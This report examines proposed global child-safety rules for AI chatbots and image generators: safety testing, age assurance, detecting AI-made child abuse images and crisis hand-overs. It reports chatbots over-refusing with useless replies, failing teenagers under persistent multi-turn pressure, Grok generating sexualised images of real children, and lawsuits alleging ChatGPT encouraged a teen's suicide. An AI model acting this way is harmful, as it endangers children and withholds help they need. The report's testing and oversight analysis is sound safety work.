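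The testers then need conversations, ideally real ones, but those are private and the companies hold them. It would also be wrong to send real children to a chatbot to see whether it harms them. Arif and colleagues therefore wrote questions based on what parents and teachers had described on sites such as Reddit. Mock and colleagues asked clinicians to write 106 scenarios, each with a teenager's circumstances, an opening message and facts that might come out later. A language model then played the teenager. Clinicians rated its texting style "very realistic" in seven of twelve assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no actual teenagers checked it.

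Single questions can identify a chatbot that provides something dangerous on request. In *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) tested whether six models refused unsuitable requests from children. The results varied a good deal with the instructions the models had been given. But teenagers may keep asking after a refusal, so Mock and colleagues ran conversations of up to 20 exchanges. At certain points, they copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. For example, she might accept that the chatbot won't diagnose her in one copy and keep pressing in another. When the teenager kept pressing, the chatbots' failure rate rose by 11.8 percentage points for diagnosing mental illness and 11.9 for helping with drug misuse.

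Tests can produce tens of thousands of conversations, so a second language model usually grades them and people check a sample. The grader that Mock and colleagues chose agreed with the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those judgements were only about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. On how well the chatbot had replied, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked a second parent to regrade a sample of replies. The two parents agreed on 78% of them, so an automated grader can hardly be expected to agree with parents more often than that.

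The company then needs a pass mark. Guterres didn't suggest one, and a careless choice could make chatbots worse. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a dummy model that answered everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request." It passed 99.9% of the time, because their benchmark contains only requests that a model should decline or redirect. That answer is useless to a child who has just mentioned hurting himself. Arif and colleagues also score whether a reply is kind, whether a child could understand it and whether it directs the child to a safe adult. By that standard, 83.8% of the replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. A sensible pass mark would probably allow almost none of the gravest failures, tolerate more clumsy wording, and require a minimum level of helpfulness.

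The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions. Developers could train a model to do well on a fixed set of questions and little else, so Krishna-Kumar and colleagues have kept some prompts unpublished for later use. Because children will say things that no clinician thought to put in a scenario, the company would also need to look for failures in real conversations after release, through complaints, reports from parents and automated searches.

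### Results from 2026

| Source | Age of the child | What testers ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock and colleagues | 13–17 | 32,555 simulated conversations, 18 chatbots | 43.3% failure rate, or 24.9% when told the user was a teenager |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Various, plus people who might harm children | 500 prompts, seven models | Failure rates from 2.3% to 58.0% |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 500 questions, 13 models | 2.74 to 3.31 out of 5, and above 3.8 when told the child's age |
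| KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* | 10–12 and 13–17 | 1,144 simulated conversations, 11 apps | 47% failed |
| Common Sense Media, in Axios | 11 and 15 | More than 2,600 searches on Google | "Unacceptable risk" |

Mock and colleagues chose difficult scenarios and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, including those where the teenager kept pressing. The 43.3% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that chatbots fail teenagers in nearly half of their conversations. Google made a similar point about Common Sense Media's searches, calling them "contrived" and unlike the way people use its search engine. That is a good reason not to treat these percentages as rates of everyday failure, but it is a weaker defence of the product, because safety tests, like car crash tests, deliberately create conditions that are uncommon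 in normal use.

Some of the failures don't look contrived. KORA's testers found that ten of the eleven apps let a child share a full name, an address and details of the school day without any warning. Axios reported that Google's AI Mode completed whole homework assignments, the use of AI that Strömberg and colleagues blamed for falling exam marks.

The most encouraging result is how much chatbots improve when told they are talking to a child. Every model that Herlin tested did better when given the child's age, by 26 points on average. In the study by Mock and colleagues, an instruction written for teenagers cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. However, many of the replies that no longer failed earned only a partial pass, and the failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. An instruction seems to work better at stopping a chatbot from doing something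 than at getting it to detect something.

A product's settings and marketing are a poor guide to how it responds in conversation. KORA also reviewed each app's filters, policies and parental controls, which looked safer than the conversations did. Apps built for schools did better than companion apps and general assistants. However, Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), based on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps, found that they were often no safer than general chatbots. An engaging style may be a drawback. Among the 47 models that Xing and colleagues tested, the more interactive ones tended to be less suitable for the child's age.

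Rankings of companies need more caution. Anthropic's Claude models did best in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test, and another company's model had the highest failure rate, but a Claude model carried 70% of the weight in the automated grade. The researchers chose the weights to match human judgements, and Anthropic also came out ahead in KORA's comparison of models. A Claude grader doesn't always favour Claude. The one that Mock and colleagues used gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the lowest failure rate without added instructions. Still, a regulator would be wise not to let any company's model grade its competitors.

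Language may be the biggest gap in these tests, since the proposal is addressed to the whole world. Most of the tests were in English only. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in the other three languages, with smaller models especially weak. Passing a test in English is therefore very little evidence that a model is safe for children who use it in Urdu.

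### How many clean conversations are enough

Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no failures. If the chance of failure in each conversation is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean conversations would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

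An upper limit of 1 failure in 1,000 means that if children hold a million conversations with the chatbot every day, up to 1,000 of them could go wrong. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, or ten a day, the testers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The calculation also makes three generous assumptions. The first is that the grader catches every failure. If it caught only four in five, 3,000 clean results would show a failure rate below about 1 in 800. The second is that the conversations are independent, but versions of the same scenario have a lot in common, so 983 versions of 106 scenarios provide less evidence than 983 separate tests. The third is that the test conversations resemble what children actually say, which is the hardest to check from outside the company.

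Testers can learn more from a small test by concentrating on dangerous topics. Suppose only one conversation in 100 raises a serious risk and the rest are harmless. Then 3,000 clean results from risky conversations would put the overall failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Without this focus, testers would need 300,000 clean results to reach the same limit. But they would have to know which conversations are risky and how common they are, and only the company has the records that show this.

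Current tests are much smaller than this. KORA used 104 conversations per app, four for each of 26 risks. An app that failed half the time on one of those risks would still have about a 6% chance of passing all four conversations. Small tests are good enough for now because the products fail so often that far fewer than 300,000 conversations will reveal it. They won't be enough to certify a chatbot that fails rarely but has tens of millions of young users.

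### Finding out who is a child

Guterres's rule covers any system "a child can reach", so a company has to know who its users are, either to keep children out or to give them a safer version. Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. There are four main ways to do it:

- **Declared age:** the user types in a date of birth. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child can lie.
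- **Documents:** the user shows a passport or identity card. This is accurate if the document belongs to the person holding it, but many children and some adults don't have one.
- **Face estimation:** software guesses the user's age from a photograph or video.
- **Inference from behaviour:** the company estimates age from what the user writes, when they write it and how they use the account. A teacher who asks for help with a worksheet for ten-year-olds may look like a ten-year-old.

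Facial age estimation has the best public measurements, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software that companies submit. NIST found that the most accurate algorithm in 2014 was wrong by an average of 4.3 years. Ten years later, an algorithm from the company Yoti was wrong by an average of 1.88 years for people aged 13 to 16, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The two figures come from different groups of people, so the difference between them doesn't reliably measure progress. An average error of 1.88 years is still too large to reliably tell a twelve-year-old from a thirteen-year-old.

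For child safety, the important error is what NIST calls a false positive, when the software judges someone to be above an age limit they haven't reached. Yoti's rate for children aged 8 to 12 was 8.3%. Companies can lower the rate by setting the software's threshold well above the legal age. In a "Challenge 25" check, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way, so a seventeen-year-old would have to look at least 25 to get through. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in a later round of NIST results had a false positive rate of 1.7% in that check, give or take a percentage point. But many adults in their early twenties would have to show a document. Errors also differ by sex and region of birth, so some groups would face these extra checks more often.

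There seems to be no comparable public test of how well AI systems infer from behaviour that a user is a child. In Arif and colleagues' study, hints such as a mention of a school friend or a drawing improved models' answers, though by less than stating the child's age did. But a company can't infer much from a user's first message, which may be the one that matters.

The main objection to age assurance is privacy. To keep some children safe, a company would have to collect documents, face scans or behavioural profiles from everyone, including adults. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and a record linking those questions to a passport would be valuable to a blackmailer. A child who wants to ask about abuse at home may also give up if asked for identification.

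Supporters of age checks reply that a separate firm can do the check and pass on only a yes or no, so the chatbot company never sees the document and the checking firm never sees the conversation. They add that software that estimates age from a face can run on the user's phone, which then deletes the picture. Governments seem to want a compromise like this. In June, digital ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, endorsed age assurance that is "rights-respecting and appropriate", according to UNICEF's *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* (2026). Users would still have to trust unfamiliar firms, which could be hacked.

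A company could avoid much of the problem by giving everyone the safer version and asking for proof of age only from people who want something else. This looks like the best option for a general-purpose chatbot, since Herlin's results suggest that models can already behave more safely but don't do so by default. An adult who never wants a romantic role-play would lose little and would not have to prove their age. The approach works less well for frank medical or sexual information, which many adults and some teenagers need.

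### Who could oversee the tests

Government regulators are the obvious choice for independent oversight. The UN's joint statement, as published by its telecommunications agency, the ITU, encourages states to identify government bodies with "a clear authority" to protect children's rights in relation to AI. Regulators can demand documents, but few employ child psychologists and AI engineers.

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute has some of that expertise. Common Sense Media says the institute plans to set standards, publish tests that developers can run themselves, and rate products much as crash tests rate cars. Egypt Independent reported that its annual budget starts at $20 million and that its backers, which include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, have no say in its research. Their funding has not obviously made the ratings lenient. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals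 of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists ChatGPT-5 as "high risk" and Claude as "moderate risk". Even so, the institute depends on companies it rates, which gives it a reason to avoid losing their support, and it has no power to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) proposes an international institute for young people's AI safety. In November, the company signed a charter on safer AI for children at the Paris Peace Forum and promised $2 million for research, including better ways to measure AI's risks and benefits. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, researchers keep control of their conclusions and publish negative results under the charter. These protections are useful for research, but oversight in Guterres's sense would also require someone with the power to block a release.

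Any overseer would need more access than outside testers have now. The published tests in the table all examined products already available, so an overseer would have to get a new model before the public did. It would need the version that children receive, including the company's own instructions to the model. Mock and colleagues had to write an approximation of such instructions because many companies keep theirs secret. The overseer would also need notice of updates and some information about real use. Herlin has asked AI companies to share anonymised usage data, because only they can see what children ask and when distress appears. Anonymising a child's account of her family is difficult, so it may be safer for overseers to examine such records inside the company than to take copies away.

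### Cost, delay and the tools children would lose

The cost of testing depends mostly on how much of it people do. Automated tests are cheap. Developers can run KORA's benchmark on their own apps for free, and KORA says setup should take less than an hour. One developer, Pebble, changed its model supplier after seeing its results. But a person reviewing 300,000 conversations at five minutes each would need about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A start-up could not pay for that, so a strict rule might leave children with products from only a few big firms. One remedy would be to let small developers rely on tests of the underlying model and check only what they have added.

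One objection to testing before release is that it can delay updates that make a product safer. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found a 58% failure rate for GPT-5.4 and a substantial improvement in GPT-5.5. A rule that delayed every release for months could have kept children on GPT-5.4 for longer. Automated tests for small updates and a full review for large ones would reduce the problem, provided the company doesn't decide alone which updates are small.

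The most serious objection is that children would lose tools that help them. A company that finds testing too expensive may simply ban under-18s. Some children would then go without, and others would enter a false date of birth and get the adult version, with fewer protections than before. OpenAI, which has an interest in keeping young users, compares access to safe AI with the spread of literacy. Common Sense Media doesn't want teenagers to use ChatGPT for companionship or mental-health advice, but it quotes Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, as calling the chatbot "valuable for learning and creativity".

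Medicine regulators weigh benefits against harms, whereas the rule "Prove it is safe" covers only harm. Taken literally, it would keep a good AI tutor from a child with no other help until someone had ruled out every risk, which nobody can do. The rule would be easier to defend if testers also measured what children gain and counted useless refusals as failures.

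## Preventing AI-made sexual images of children

The second rule bans generating sexual images of children. It requires no weighing of benefits against harms, because these images have no benefit. The ban applies to companies that make or run image generators. The duty Guterres attached to it, to "detect, report and remove" the images, also applies to social networks and storage services, where the images may end up regardless of who made them.

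The pledge covers any system a child can reach, which is too narrow for this rule. A child can be the victim of an image generator she has never used, since someone else may have her photograph. Read literally, the rule would exempt a generator that kept out everyone under 18. To work, the rule would have to cover every generator, whatever the age of its users.

Child sexual abuse material means sexual images of children, including images that AI has made or altered. Some AI images show a child who doesn't exist, and others are made from an ordinary photograph of a real child, as when a pupil uses a "nudify" app on a classmate. Offenders also use such fakes to blackmail children, according to *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

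In those cases the victim is obvious. UNICEF argues that even when no real child is identifiable, the images normalise abuse, fuel demand and make it harder for police to find children who need help. The effect on demand is hard to establish, but the problem for police is clear. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine abuse images, can often tell that a picture is synthetic only because they recognise the victim and know that the event never happened, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). An officer without that knowledge could spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a photograph of a real child as synthetic.

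### Reports, images and victims

The main sources of figures count different things. The IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have confirmed as illegal, and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the latest total. NCMEC counts reports to its CyberTipline, where companies and the public report suspected abuse. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers Report Remove, a British service for children who want sexual images of themselves taken down. UNICEF's figure, from a study with INTERPOL and the children's charity network ECPAT, is a number of children rather than images or reports.

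| Source | What it counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | AI-made still images confirmed by the IWF | 6,310 (January to June 2026) | 4,512 (all of 2025) |
| IWF | AI-made videos | 3,443 (2025) | 13 (2024) |
| CADE | Reports from UK children who believe an image of them is faked | 420 (January to June 2026) | 397 (all of 2025) |
| NCMEC | Reports marked as involving generative AI | 1.5 million (2025) | 67,000 (2024) |
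| UNICEF | Children in 11 countries who said their images had been turned into sexual deepfakes | At least 1.2 million (in one year) | None |

The IWF's analysts confirmed 40% more AI-made images in six months than in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that this total excludes videos. The IWF reports that the number of videos grew by 26,385%, a figure that is so high largely because the count started at 13.

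AI-made material is still a small part of the IWF's work. It received 491 reports containing such material in 2025, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), puts the IWF's confirmed reports that year at 311,610, so fewer than 1 in 600 involved AI. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so the number of images doesn't show how many victims there are. The IWF also searches for material itself, so its totals depend partly on where its analysts look.

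NCMEC's 1.5 million reports are the most alarming of the totals for AI-made images, but also the least informative. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of them after scanning the data it used to train its models. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion over the total to a single box on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for AI-made pictures, typed requests, and old photographs found in training data. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-made material, and that it had set its scan to flag too much rather than too little, so many of the reports probably didn't involve abuse images. For six months, newspapers and a US Senate press release had treated the increase in reports as a surge in AI-made images.

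About 400,000 of the reports did not come from Amazon. More than 182,000 of these concern people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images, but only about 7,000 are in NCMEC's category for users who had actually generated or possessed them. Another 133,000 don't explain how AI was involved.

Companies also fail to flag many AI-made files in their reports. Between 2023 and 2025, they flagged just over 11,000, while NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000. Changes in the law can affect the totals too. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after a 2024 law required American companies to report it, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, though trafficking itself almost certainly didn't rise that much.

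UNICEF's figure comes closest to measuring what worried Guterres, the number of children affected. It must be an estimate scaled up from a sample, and it relies on children knowing that a fake exists. UNICEF said the share reached 1 in 25 in some of the countries, but *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (Global Issues, 2026) presented this as the average for all 11. NCMEC has identified only about 275 victims of AI-made abuse images since 2023. Even if UNICEF's estimate is several times too high, hardly any of these children come to a hotline's attention.

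### Safeguards before anyone sees the image

Developers train image generators on enormous collections of pictures, many of them from the public web, and some of those pictures show real abuse. Developers can remove known abuse images before training. Amazon compares its training data with lists of such images and removes the matches, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. This method misses any abuse image that nobody has listed. Even removing every abuse image doesn't guarantee a safe model, because a generator can combine things it learned separately.

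Amazon's decision to flag too much makes sense for filtering training data, since a developer loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless picture, but much less sense for reports to the authorities, which someone has to read. The reports Amazon sent contained so little information that NCMEC could not act on them.

Once a model is in use, the company can use software to check the user's words and any uploaded picture, and refuse a request before the model generates anything. This easily stops undisguised requests, and the company can close the account and report the user. But the software checks only the request, and a harmless-looking request may still produce an illegal picture. A very strict filter may also block a teenager who asks what to do about a fake image of herself.

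A second program can check the finished picture before the user sees it, which catches illegal results however the request was worded. Age is hard to judge because a person who doesn't exist has no date of birth and facial age estimation is imprecise. A company can leave a wide margin for error, as a "Challenge 25" check does, or block all sexual images, which is simpler and safer but prevents adults from making some lawful ones.

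All of these checks depend on the company controlling the model. None of them affects an image that someone made elsewhere and then uploaded.

### Matching known images

The most established way to detect images already in circulation is to match their digital fingerprints. Software reduces a picture to a short code, called a hash. The simplest hashes identify exact copies of a file. Others, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, are based on how the picture looks, so a resized copy gets a similar code. The software compares the new code with each code on a list and reports a match if the difference is below a set threshold. Raising the threshold finds more copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

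NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 the list held 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. More than 2,000 companies are registered to send reports to the CyberTipline, so most of them don't use this list.

Matching works well because offenders share the same pictures repeatedly. Of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, only 48% were unique. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Automatic matching can find such copies quickly and spares analysts from looking at them again.

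Matching against a list of known images can't find a newly generated one, because the list contains only pictures that someone has already found and checked. According to the British factsheet, the scans that border officers run on travellers' phones have the same limit. A scan takes about 15 seconds and detects only material already in the police database, so it would miss a new photograph of abuse as well as a new AI-made picture. AI makes this limit more serious because it can produce new pictures much faster than analysts can review them.

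Once a hash of an AI-made picture is on the list, matching finds its copies as it would for any other image. Victims can also speed this up through NCMEC's free Take It Down service, which creates hashes of sexual images of people under 18 and passes them to participating platforms. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions, covering over 273,000 images and videos. However, the young person has to know the image exists, and the service can't remove it from platforms that don't take part.

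### Finding new images and reporting them

Companies use classifiers to find images that aren't on any list. A classifier is a program trained on examples to estimate how likely it is that a picture shows abuse. It makes mistakes, and when nearly all the pictures it checks are innocent, even a low error rate can lead it to flag many innocent ones.

Suppose users upload a million pictures, of which 100 show abuse. A classifier that catches 95% of the abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 95 pictures of abuse and about 1,000 innocent ones. More than nine in ten of its alerts would be false, and some might be family photographs of a toddler in the bath. A person therefore has to review the alerts before anyone accuses the user of a crime. The work is slow and distressing, and it means a company employee sees private family pictures.

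American law requires companies to report suspected abuse material to NCMEC once they become aware of it, but it doesn't generally require them to look for it. Guterres's rule would go further, because under it companies "must detect" the images. The American duty has effects well beyond the United States. In 2025, 77% of CyberTipline reports concerned uploads by users in other countries, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories.

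A report helps only if police can act on it. More than 10% of the reports from industry in 2025 didn't contain enough information to show where the offence had taken place. NCMEC named 12 companies that left out this information in more than half their reports, including Amazon's AI division, xAI, and Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI. A rule that counted reports without checking their quality would reward companies for sending NCMEC reports that police can't use.

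To get images removed, NCMEC sends repeated notices to the services that host them until someone deals with the content. It issued more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and removal took an average of 2.6 days. That is faster than most complaints are handled, but a fake nude can spread through a whole school in an afternoon.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers release their models openly, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer. Researchers can then study the model, and small firms can build on it without paying a large one. But the developer can no longer refuse a request, check a picture or close an account. If it discovers a flaw, it can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

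Offenders have also adapted some open models to make abuse images. The IWF warns that these models are very hard to remove because people can share them privately and use them offline. Developers of open models therefore have to do nearly all their prevention before release, through testing and their choice of training data. After release, enforcement has to focus on the people who adapt the models and the sites that distribute them.

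Britain has written a criminal offence that covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying something made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The government says the offence won't criminalise AI developers whose products others misuse. That protects makers of general-purpose models, but it also means a developer who releases one carelessly wouldn't be committing this offence.

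In October, the news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) described adapting and distributing such models as already illegal in Britain. But in August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the offence as not in force.

### The legal obstacle to testing

Directly testing whether an image generator can produce sexual images of children means trying to make one, and in Britain making such an image is a crime, even for a safety tester. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) says that this prevented developers from testing their systems. They could still check indirectly, for instance by measuring how well a model recognises requests it should refuse, but that doesn't show what the model would produce when it fails to refuse.

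The British government proposed a solution in November 2025. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) sets out a new legal defence for people who test technology for this purpose. The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. According to Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, the testers could include technology companies and child-protection charities. The IWF has offered to audit models independently before and after their release.

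The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The Act's passage didn't by itself authorise anyone to start testing under the new defence. A minister must first use a power in the Act to permit particular organisations to do this work, according to the government's factsheet.

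One objection is that testers would deliberately create more of the material the law is meant to eliminate. They would have to see it, store it securely and destroy it afterwards, and a leak would be disastrous. These risks are good reasons to authorise few organisations and inspect them closely, but weaker reasons to ban testing altogether, because without it offenders may be the first to learn that a safeguard doesn't work.

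A bigger weakness is that the defence permits testing but doesn't require it, so a company can still release an image generator that no authorised tester has examined. The IWF wants binding legislation that would make companies build systems incapable of producing abuse images, which is close to Guterres's rule. No test could prove that a system can't produce them, so such a law would need to specify which tests and safeguards are enough.

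### Grok

The issue drew wide public attention because of Grok, the chatbot that xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or nearly undressed, and it posted many of the results publicly. The results included semi-nude and sexually explicit images of children as well as women, according to To Vima's *UNICEF Warns 1 Million Children Exposed to AI Deepfakes*.

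Several of the usual safeguards would have done little here. Removing abuse material from the training data wouldn't have been enough, because users supplied ordinary photographs. Matching against known images wouldn't have caught the results, which were new. Stopping them required Grok to refuse the requests or check its pictures before posting them. Grok posted directly to X, so there was no separate platform that might have caught what its own checks missed.

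X first limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse Grok but did not make the model safer. A few days later, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appear in revealing clothing. That was a real change to the safeguards, though a company could have tested for such an obvious misuse before launch.

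Regulators responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Both investigations covered, among other things, whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features. Opening an investigation isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but penalties can reach 10% of worldwide revenue under the British law and 6% under the European one.

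xAI was on NCMEC's list for 2025, but NCMEC also saw significant improvements in the quality of the company's reports to the authorities in early 2026. More of the reports were ones that police could act on or that helped hosting services remove images.

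## Passing a child in distress to a person

To follow the third rule of the pledge, a company needs both software and a person who is ready to talk to a child, whereas it can block an illegal image with software alone. When a child shows signs of distress, Guterres said in Geneva, "the system must stop and connect them to real human support." This transfer from software to a person is a crisis hand-over.

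Most of the rule's terms are open to interpretation. "Signs of distress" could include tears over a bad mark as well as talk of suicide. "Stop" could mean ending the conversation or only setting the homework aside. A company could claim to have connected a child to help by displaying a phone number, though a frightened child may never call it.

### The lawsuits

Guterres added that when a child comes to harm, the answer must never be "the algorithm did it". Several American families have sued, arguing that the company is responsible.

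Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, died by suicide in 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Her lawyers said Character.AI had few if any ways to protect him or to tell an adult about his conversations, according to Legal Reader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026). Garcia also said the chatbot presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

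Character.AI replied that its chatbot's messages were free speech protected by the US constitution. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The law firm K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that the court also treated the app as a "product", so Garcia could rely on the law about defective goods. These rulings did not establish that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

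No jury heard the case, so Garcia's allegations remain unproven. In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle her lawsuit and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit, and the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

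*Raine v. OpenAI* has not come to trial. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025, and his parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, adds in its *Litigation Case Study* that self-harm flags on his account rose tenfold while ChatGPT kept asking him follow-up questions.

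OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

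The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. ChatGPT may have recommended help a hundred times and continued the conversation each time. If so, the case supports Guterres's choice of the word "connect", because the recommendations didn't bring a person into the conversation. It would still be unclear whether ChatGPT caused the death, because that depends on what Adam would have done without it.

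In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped Raine with eleven other cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most seem to concern adults. Of the eight cases in the lawyers' motion, only Raine and Lacey, which is about a 17-year-old, involve minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI knew more suits were coming and asked people to reserve judgment in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

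One of the later suits concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed it in October with another firm, says he had no history of mental-health problems and that, over three months, ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. This is one side's account, and no court has tested it. If it is accurate, it is a hard case for the third rule, because a boy asking about the meaning of life may show no sign of distress that software or a teacher would recognise.

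State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and they focus particularly on what it told parents. A state may find it easier to prove that a company made a misleading promise than that a chatbot caused a particular death.

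### From the first sign to a phone call

Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with an essay. She says she has hardly slept all week, and an hour later she writes that nobody would notice if she were gone. Before ChatGPT can pass her to a person, it has to detect that something is wrong, and software that reads one message at a time could easily miss it. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards worked well in short exchanges but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025).

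OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to interpret a request in light of earlier messages. A separate model also writes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, but they still record a person's worst moments. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some probably contain mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal the next time she asks about her essay.

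The system then has to judge how serious the situation is. The boy from Texas who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK before a chemistry test was nervous, and offering him a helpline would have been odd. A child with a plan to hurt herself needs a person at once. The largest group is probably the children in between, who are miserable but in no immediate danger.

Next, ChatGPT changes how it replies. OpenAI trains it to refuse details that could help someone hurt themselves, to calm the conversation and to suggest people who could help. The company has also moved sensitive conversations from some of its models to others that handle them more safely. A message gives the number of a local crisis line, which in the United States is 988, and OpenAI has added hotlines that a user can reach with one click. The child still has to contact the hotline and explain the problem again to a stranger.

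### Alerting a parent

The last step doesn't depend on the child asking for help. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), and OpenAI followed in September. A parent can link their ChatGPT account to that of a teenager aged 13 to 17. If the software flags a conversation as a serious self-harm risk, a human reviewer decides whether to alert the parent by email, text message or app notification, according to Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025).

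OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that alerts to parents briefly describe the type of concern and never include the conversation. It also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Reviewers now look for signs of eating disorders too. The parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does it.

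A review takes time. When the alerts began, parents could expect an alert hours after the software had flagged a conversation, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*. OpenAI has since introduced a similar service for adults, who can choose a friend or relative to receive alerts. OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it tries to review those cases in under an hour, which would still be a long time for a child in immediate danger.

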